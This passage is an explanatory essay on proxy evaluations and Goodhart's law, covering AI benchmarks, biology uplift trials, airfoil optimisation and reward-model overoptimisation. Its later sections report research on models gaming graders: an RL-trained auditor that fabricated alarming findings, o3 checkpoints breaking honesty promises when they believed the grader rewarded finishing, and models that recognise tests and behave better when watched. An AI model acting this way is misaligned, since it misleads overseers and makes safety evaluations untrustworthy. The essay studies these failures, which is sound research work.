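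The labels are a weak reference. Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the 92 pairs are the clearest cases rather than typical ones. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had used little computation and had no web access. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

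*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a test that does depend on experimental results. Models choose a series of experiments on a fixed problem, a separate agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computation the models need to match a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best expert on each task. Choosing experiments with feedback after each one is a different skill from comparing written plans, so a model could do well on this test and still judge proposals poorly.

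## Replacing real work with simpler tasks

Grading a research proposal takes much less work than carrying out the research, but it is a different task. Evaluators often deliberately substitute a simpler task like this for the real one.

| Real task | Simpler task | What the simpler task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question freely | Choosing one of four answers | Thinking of the possible answers |
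| Producing working software | Writing code that a grader only reads | Running the code and fixing what breaks |
| A project lasting several days | A task lasting an hour or less | Planning, and recovering from early mistakes |
| Carrying out a laboratory procedure | Answering questions about it | Manual skill, and noticing when something has gone wrong |

The simpler task is usually one part of the real one, so a model that fails it will probably fail the real task too. A high score is weaker evidence about the real task, because the parts left out may be the hard ones.

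Multiple choice shows how difficult it can be to correct for a simplification. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will score 55% on average, and rescaling the scores so that pure guessing gets zero corrects this to 40%. If the model can also rule out two of the options on every question it doesn't know, it will average 70%, or 60% after rescaling, because the correction accounts for random guessing but not for the help that the options give. It would still get only 40% if it had to answer without seeing the options.

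### Code that nobody runs

PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips running the agent's code, costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500. Starace and colleagues measured only part of this saving, the drop in grading cost from $66 to $10 per paper. The larger part comes from the agent's own work, which they expected to take half as long if the agent didn't have to run anything.

The full benchmark's scores for each type of criterion suggest that Code-Dev would have ranked the agents of early 2025 well, even though o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, which is low for a proxy. The table shows five of the ten agents, with scores in percent.

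| Agent | Full score | Code looks correct | Code ran | Results match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, made to use all its time | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The code score puts 43 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten agents in the same order as the full score, a decision accuracy of 96%. These code scores come from full runs rather than separate Code-Dev runs, but the one agent that did both had almost the same code score in each (43.3% and 43.4%).

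The agreement is high because the agents could do little except write code. By a rough calculation, o1 earned about 90% of its full score on criteria that Code-Dev keeps. The lower correlation within o1's results probably reflects differences between papers. For one paper, 872 of the 921 criteria concern the code itself, but for another only 126 of 1,963 do.

Code-Dev should become less accurate as agents get better at running the code they write. Suppose code criteria carry half the weight, and two agents both score 80% on them. If one scores 10% on everything else and the other 70%, their full scores are 45% and 75%, but both get 80% on Code-Dev. People who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs were already closer to this situation. Their best attempts at three of the papers scored 72% for code, 20% for running it and 9% for results.

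Code-Dev also keeps the criteria that the AI grader handles worst. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets a little under 0.5, the grader scored 0.94 on results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. Checking a number in an output file is easier than deciding from the source code whether a method is right.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) simplified the test further. It used a small official subset of Code-Dev with an AI grader, and gave two types of agent only one hour because the original PaperBench agents had gained little after that. The time limit suits those agents, but it would distort a comparison with people. In the original study, o1 led the human participants in the early hours, so a one-hour test would have ranked it first. It then stopped improving, and the humans overtook it after about a day. On three papers, the best human attempts reached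 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

### Knowledge questions and laboratory work

Evaluators often use written questions to judge whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous work in biology. The models of mid-2025 did very well on these questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. In their own study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

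*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested the same question in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The team randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

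| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on written problems | | | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Completed the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Success on a typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant, but the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

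Other results suggest that AI gave some help. After seeing the low completion rates, the team decided to pool the results from all five tasks, and estimated an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The written and laboratory studies used many of the same models, but their intervals for the effect of AI narrowly miss overlapping. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two ratios measure different things in different people. Still, a prediction of a fourfold improvement in the laboratory, based on the written study, would have been far too high.

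Users probably account for part of the gap. Experts write benchmark questions and include the relevant details, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and whether the answer is right. In the written study, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and in the one task where the team could check, people who used the models more did not succeed more often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching a procedure teaches things that text doesn't.

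The trial doesn't show how much later models would help. Most of the participants' work relied on models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available to them on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Users' skill and the software around the models have also changed since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. An evaluator can't extrapolate from the result either, because one trial provides only one point on the curve that links written scores to laboratory success.

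### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) simplifies real work much less than most benchmarks do. It contains 240 projects, most of which clients had bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

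The team first tried detailed criteria for each project, as in PaperBench, but found that work could meet them and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators agreed in their overall judgments more than 94% of the time, but the agents failed nearly every project, so high agreement would be expected even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time.

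The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5% on whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues noted that AI models were by then close to human level on shorter tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web search. Performance on the short tasks therefore predicted performance on whole projects very poorly.

The rate then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for the model released in November 2026. Better models account for only part of the early rise, because for Fable 5 the testers also used a stronger scaffold, allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

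Anthropic's page also lists results on ordinary benchmarks for the same models. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 65.6 | 74.2 | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 83.5 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) | 61.5 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 52.0 |
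| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robots) | 27.6 | 64.9 | 39.4 | 29.8 |

From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled, while scores on the exam, computer-use and knowledge-work tests rose by only 5 to 9 points. Whether those tests missed most of the improvement depends on the scale. The share of failures fell by 29% on the Remote Labor Index, 25% on the exam and 35% on the computer-use test. A model that already passes most of a test can't gain many points, however much it improves. Scores on the simulated-robot test, which had been low, rose even more than those on the Remote Labor Index.

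Fable 5.2 ranks first on all five tests, but the results for the other models vary from test to test. GPT-6 Astra is more than 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on the exam, but the two are only half a point apart on the Remote Labor Index, well within the margin of error. AA-Briefcase's other scoring method, an Elo rating, puts Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of Fable 5.2, although Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many freelance projects.

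Evaluators sometimes use time horizons to extrapolate from short tasks to long projects, assuming that work gets harder for AI as it takes people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often on the long freelance projects as on the short ones, or slightly more often. The models could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. An evaluator could not have used project length to predict a model's success on this wider range of work from its results on short coding tasks.

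The Center tried to make the index cheaper by replacing the human evaluators with an automatic judge, an agent that opens and inspects the files as a client would. After the team adjusted one setting, the judge matched the average human verdict on earlier models, but it rated two newer models far too highly.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
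| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it made the kind of mistake that matters for claims about absolute performance. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to supply a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. It made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice the flaws.

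Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of real work, including physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, but the index's written instructions already specify this.

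### Writing code and releasing software

In software development, researchers can check how far success on one part of a job carries through to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

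| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at every stage, from a 180% increase in commits to a 30% increase in releases. The study also covered four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

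Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and extra code can't replace that work. Their model combines the output of one stage, X, with the human effort at the next, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input does little to make up for a lack of the other. If the two inputs count equally, the formula for output is

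Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When X and H are both 1, output is 1. If AI doubles X and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If X grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are only an example, but output has a ceiling with any weights.

A coding benchmark measures something close to X. Its scores could keep rising while the amount of finished software hardly changes, though the two could move together again if AI also took over reviewing. Developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, so matching can't rule out every other difference between them and the comparison group. The study's only measures of quality, ratings and downloads, are indirect, and its data leave out software that companies build for internal use. But the results are consistent with METR's finding that project maintainers would reject many patches that pass the automatic tests.

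### Cheap tests as triggers for expensive ones

AI companies' safety policies use simple tests in a different way, to decide how closely to examine a model. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the new version, says the company now improves its models more often, so it has built automated evaluations that can keep up, while continuing expert-led "deep dives". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, describes the automated evaluations as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

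An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated the logic more explicitly. The company could release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. If a model needed stronger safeguards, the company had to add them before release. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in effect since July 8, instead has a main chapter on risk reports and their external review, and covers the old safety levels only in an appendix.

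Screening saves a lot of money as long as most models fail the cheap test. Suppose the cheap test costs $10,000 and the thorough one $1 million, and a company develops 20 models. If two of them pass the cheap test, the company spends $2.2 million on testing instead of $20 million.

When a simpler test is used to screen for danger, it only has to avoid clearing a dangerous model. It doesn't need to predict the result of the full test accurately. An easier version of the real task is well suited to this, because an agent that can't write plausible code for an experiment won't replicate the paper. But the inference fails if the testers use a weak scaffold or allow too little time. o1's full PaperBench score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when a different scaffold stopped it from quitting early, so a tester using the first scaffold would have placed it much further below any threshold.

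It also fails if the safety margin is too small. A company that finds one model well below a threshold may wrongly assume that the next version will be below it too. Between two successive versions of Fable, the score on the Remote Labor Index jumped from 17.9% to 41.3%. A margin based on the slower gains in most of the other tests would have been too small.

### When every new model passes

Once all new models pass the cheap test, the test no longer shows which ones need a closer look. In the example above, the company would spend $20.2 million, slightly more than if it had skipped the cheap test. The company then has three main options.

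A developer can write a harder test, but its pass mark needs some connection to real danger, and only expensive evaluations can provide that connection. Biology has very few such evaluations. Hong and colleagues describe their trial as the largest and longest of its kind, but it covers only one generation of models.

A company can run the expensive evaluation on every model, but if it releases models every few months, it would have to delay each one or accept results about earlier models. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. Two new models came out before the participants had finished.

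A developer can also assume that a model is dangerous and add safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic takes roughly this approach with Fable 5.2, which it describes as capable enough for people to misuse to build bioweapons. Its software therefore passes many biology questions to less capable models. This approach doesn't require an exact measurement, but it inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic has already had to adjust the biology safeguards on Fable 5 to reduce false alarms, and biologists can apply for fuller access. The developer also can't tell from this assumption when a model will need still stronger safeguards.

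Better measurement could make the expensive evaluations more useful. Only nine of the 153 participants in the laboratory trial succeeded completely, too few to compare the groups precisely. Recording how far each person got through the 22 steps gave the team information about nearly everyone, at little extra cost. A shorter trial that measured progress this way might detect an effect before the next model is released, although early progress is itself a proxy for finishing the work.

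## What happens when a proxy becomes the target

Engineers and AI developers also use proxies to decide what to build. They search for the wing shape with the lowest computed drag, or train a model to raise its score from an automatic grader. The search ends at a candidate with an extreme score. People check proxies on ordinary candidates, few of which have such extreme scores, so a proxy that agrees well with the true measure in those checks may not do so for the candidate the search finds. People usually state Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

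### Choosing the best of many candidates

In the simplest case, a candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus independent noise. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best proxy score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and noise have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the top-scoring candidate's true quality averages only about 2.3.

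| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Highest true quality available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's score overstates its true quality, and the error grows with the size of the search. A larger search is still useful because the winner's true quality rises too. Anyone who knows the two variances can estimate the winner's quality by multiplying its score by the share of the variance that comes from quality, which is one half here.

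The ranking degrades more. The correlation between proxy and quality is 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy score, because these candidates differ little in score while their noise varies almost as much as it does in the full set. A proxy that separates good candidates from bad ones can therefore be of little use for choosing among the top scorers.

The result also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do only mild harm. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, proxy and quality can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring candidates. For example, a flow program might occasionally fail to converge and output an impossibly low drag. A designer who tries ten shapes will probably never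 see this, but an automatic search through a million shapes will return one of the failures as the best design.

### Selection and change of regime

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes the regressional effect, which is the overestimate caused by noise, from the extremal effect, in which selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The relation can fail because the proxy leaves out terms that were small among the candidates people checked, or because the relation itself changes at some boundary. A panel code near the speed of sound has both problems, because the term it drops is no longer small and the flow's equation changes type.

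Their formula for a change of regime has two parts. If G is true quality and M is the proxy score, then

G = M + x where M ≤ a
G = M + y where M > a.

Suppose every candidate in the example with a proxy score above 3 loses 4 points of true quality. About 1.7% of candidates score that high. A developer who checks the proxy on 20 random candidates has a 71% chance of missing them all. A search through 1,000 candidates will find about 17, and the top scorer will almost certainly be one of them. Its expected quality is now 2.3 − 4 = −1.7, which is worse than that of a candidate picked at random.

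Halving the score would not have revealed this, because the 20 checked candidates probably showed no sign of the boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two effects to interpolation and extrapolation. It suggests that Bayesian statistics can handle the regressional effect, but says the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two more ways a proxy can fail. Someone may change the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Or an agent with its own goals may respond to someone's use of the measure. The second matters for AI models but does not arise with wings.

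### An airfoil tuned for one speed

A search can go wrong even when the flow program is good. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, used an Euler solver coupled to boundary-layer equations to improve the RAE 2822, a standard wing section for transonic flight. The first search minimised drag only at Mach 0.74, with lift held fixed, as a proxy for performance over the range of speeds at which an airliner's wing has to work.

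The search could reshape the wing section by adding waves of different lengths to its surface. Drela first required a certain thickness at a single point. Drag fell by 40%, but the section became too thin elsewhere to hold the wing's main structure. Drela replaced the thickness requirement with a limit on how much the structure could stretch when the wing bends, and repeated the search with 40 free parameters.

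At Mach 0.74, the new section had no shock. Its drag coefficient was 0.0112, 37% lower than the original's 0.0178. But its drag was considerably higher than the original's at lower Mach numbers, and it rose rapidly above Mach 0.74.

The shape of the upper surface explains both problems. A slight bump near the middle slowed the supersonic air gradually at Mach 0.74, which removed the shock. The surface ahead of the bump was flatter than before, which produced a strong expansion followed by a strong shock at lower Mach numbers. At higher Mach numbers, the air sped up over the bump and formed a strong shock behind it.

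Drela then minimised a weighted average of the drag at several Mach numbers, giving more weight to the higher ones.

| Mach numbers included | Bumps on the surface | Result compared with the original section |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1 | 37% less drag at 0.74, but more at lower speeds and a rapid rise above |
| 0.68 and 0.74 | 2 | Gains concentrated near the two speeds, and none above 0.74 |
| 0.68, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.76 | 4 | An attractive improvement overall, with the steep drag rise at a higher Mach number |

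Even with four speeds, the section had a small bump at the shock position for each speed. Drela regards the bumps as artefacts that would disappear if the calculation covered the speed range almost continuously.

In a second case, Drela started from the wing section he had designed by older methods in 1987 for the Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. He used a search to reduce its drag at a single value of lift. Each increase in the number of parameters lowered the drag at that value, but the improvement held over a narrower range of lift. With enough parameters the range shrank almost to nothing, so the section became worse in practice as its score improved. The search had raised a bump under a small bubble of separated air, and the bump let the flow reattach with little loss. The bubble moves when the lift changes, which leaves the bump in the wrong place. When Drela optimised at six values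 of lift, the search produced six bumps.

Drela infers from these cases that the number of conditions tested must grow roughly in proportion to the number of design parameters, because more parameters allow finer features. This quickly uses up the savings from testing few conditions. In Drela's method, the number of search steps also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters would roughly quadruple the computation.

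Designers can instead limit drag at other conditions directly. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes a search that minimised drag at the design Mach number while keeping it below a limit at another Mach number. The resulting sections had low drag at the design speed without the usual increase at lower speeds. Either way, the designer has to know which conditions matter. Drela found that the flaws in each formulation became obvious only after a search had produced a bad shape.

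### Training a model against a reward model

AI developers have often trained language models using a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model, which makes a proxy for people's judgement the target of training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when optimising against a proxy starts to do harm. They needed too many measurements to pay for human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

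They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far each had moved from the original model, the team took the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and called its square root d. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the results fitted two formulas:

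best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here R is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, R rises to a peak and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. It returns to zero when d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Someone watching only the proxy score would see it keep rising and have no reason to stop.

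The team chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then found that it predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the harm set in later and more slowly. A larger language model did not overoptimise more, although the team compared only two sizes.

Normal noise cannot explain the fall, because with noise alone true quality would keep rising with the score, as it did with the 1,000 candidates. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training will then produce answers far longer than any in those comparisons.

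These results are from 2022 and come from models based on GPT-3, with only another model as the reference. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferred answers without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward, so its reference was a proxy too. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known fault in a measure is not enough.

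*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a recent case of this problem. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model gave a more robust reward. The researchers also had to include models with no hidden bad behaviour to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. As with Drela's remedy, the score had to cover conditions that the first version left out.

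### Models that side with the grader

A language model can also learn about the grading process itself. In a December post in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) separates two ideas that people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A model is seeking reward without hacking if, for example, it sees that it could fake a test result, concludes that a grader would catch this, and solves the problem properly.

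Ordinary tests have trouble detecting this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer's intentions act alike whenever the grader and the developer agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about the grader and the developer. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Any difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much the model's actions depend on its beliefs about the grader.

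The team applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
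| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, so good behaviour in that condition depended on what the model believed would earn reward. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, though its strength varied between tests. When the documents described two authorities other than the grader, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little.

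Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 points towards the grader, and a version that others had trained to hack its rewards shifted an average of 86 points.

The trend may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but it differs from o3 in many ways, so the failed replication does not show which part of o3's training mattered.

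### How a trait spreads without being the goal

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the reward never mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training reproduces each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, the equation in its simplest form is

change in the trait's average = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward.

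Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, so the average is 52%. The covariance between this trait and success is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, and the trait's share rises by 0.016/0.52, or about 3 points, in one round. If the advantage stays the same, the share reaches 61% after ten rounds. The trait would spread even if it only accompanied the cause of the success. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait correlated with quality still spread. A trait negatively correlated with quality became rarer, and a trait absent at the start could not spread.

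Developers can forecast the result of a long training run from the model's behaviour at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. How often a behaviour appeared before training helped predict how often it appeared afterwards, but some behaviours became much more or less common. Forecasts were more accurate when they combined the starting frequency with the behaviour's advantage under the reward. The forecast is itself a proxy evaluation, and it will fail if that advantage changes as the model learns.

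Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from four organisations, addresses the same question. Its framework splits the change in a trait into contributions from different training pressures, which the researchers measured in real training runs. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis based on a toy model.

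Training a model in more environments removes narrow tricks, but it may also strengthen a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, split evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are 10 environments, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. The general strategy can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. Adding flight conditions likewise removes bumps that help an airfoil at only one speed, but the analogy is imperfect because a wing shape can't work out what the grader rewards.

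### When a model recognises a test

Air follows the same physics whether or not anyone is measuring it. Wind tunnel walls change the flow, but engineers can estimate the effect. A language model can sometimes detect from a prompt that it is being tested, and it may then answer differently.

Højmark and colleagues found this in simpler versions of their own experiment. When a prompt explicitly contrasted the grader's preference with the user's, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. Taken at face value, the result would show that the model sides with users. To avoid this misleading result, the researchers trained the beliefs about these preferences into the model instead of stating them in the prompt.

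Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly. In the team's targeted tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least some transcripts, the model took such actions without openly reasoning about the grader.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but in only 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of them. The measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. Running more of the same tests will make this estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. If the next version recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate drops to about 1.5%, even though its behaviour in ordinary use is the same. Because the error changes between versions, evaluators cannot measure it once and subtract it, and it does not cancel when they compare the two versions.

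More realistic tests should reduce the difference, but they are hard to produce automatically. Rosu and Wang note that current automated auditors often create unrealistic situations. During training, their auditor's score for audit quality reached 72.7, and its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 of Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model.

Grading a random sample of a model's ordinary work by the same standard as the test would directly measure how well the test predicts behaviour in use. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues instead compare one test condition with another. They can show that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader, but not how often it will misbehave when it believes no grader is present.

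## Correcting a proxy and detecting its failure

Anyone with results from both a proxy and its reference can use them to correct the proxy. Peherstorfer and colleagues sort such methods into three groups. Adaptation uses reference results to adjust the proxy, fusion combines results from both in one estimate, and filtering uses the proxy to decide when to run the reference model. All three still require running the reference model, because any guarantee of accuracy depends on it.

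### Modelling the discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined many runs of a fast program with a few runs of a slower, more complete one. Their basic correction is

expensive result = ρ × cheap result + discrepancy.

Here ρ is a scaling factor, not a correlation, and the discrepancy can vary with the design and the conditions. The method represents both the cheap program and the discrepancy as Gaussian processes, statistical models that assume similar inputs usually give similar outputs. The model's estimated uncertainty is small near the expensive runs and grows with distance from them. The example was an oil reservoir simulator with two versions. Forrester's *Black-box calibration for complex systems simulation* applies the idea to aerodynamics, using sparse data to correct a cheap two-dimensional potential-flow solver.

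In the next example, the proxy result is the Prandtl-Glauert factor, an estimate of the ratio of a wing section's lift slope to its value in incompressible flow. The measurements are invented and fit the formula with ρ = 0.95 and a constant discrepancy of 0.02.

| Mach number | Cheap result | Measurement | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
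| 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.85 | 1.90 | none | 1.82 |

The correction works perfectly up to Mach 0.70. But in the wind-tunnel tests of the NACA 0012, the actual value at Mach 0.85 was just under 1 in one experiment and much lower in another. A Gaussian process would give a wider interval at Mach 0.85 than at 0.70, but it uses the data it has to estimate how fast the discrepancy changes, so three points with a small, steady discrepancy would make that interval far too narrow. One measurement at Mach 0.85 would reveal the error.

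The line Starace and colleagues fitted for PaperBench has the same form, with a constant discrepancy. It predicts a full score of 41% for every agent that scores 80% on Code-Dev, whether or not the agent can run its own code.

### Rechecking at every step

A search for the best design moves away from the designs that people have checked, so a correction made at the start may soon be out of date. Trust-region optimization renews the correction as the search proceeds. Natalia Alexandrov and colleagues developed this approach for aerodynamic design in the late 1990s. Each step works as follows:

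1. Run the expensive program on the current design, and correct the cheap one so that it gives the same drag and the same slope (the rate at which drag changes with each design parameter).
2. Use the corrected cheap program to find the best design within a limited distance, called the trust radius.
3. Run the expensive program on that design, and divide the actual reduction in drag by the predicted one.
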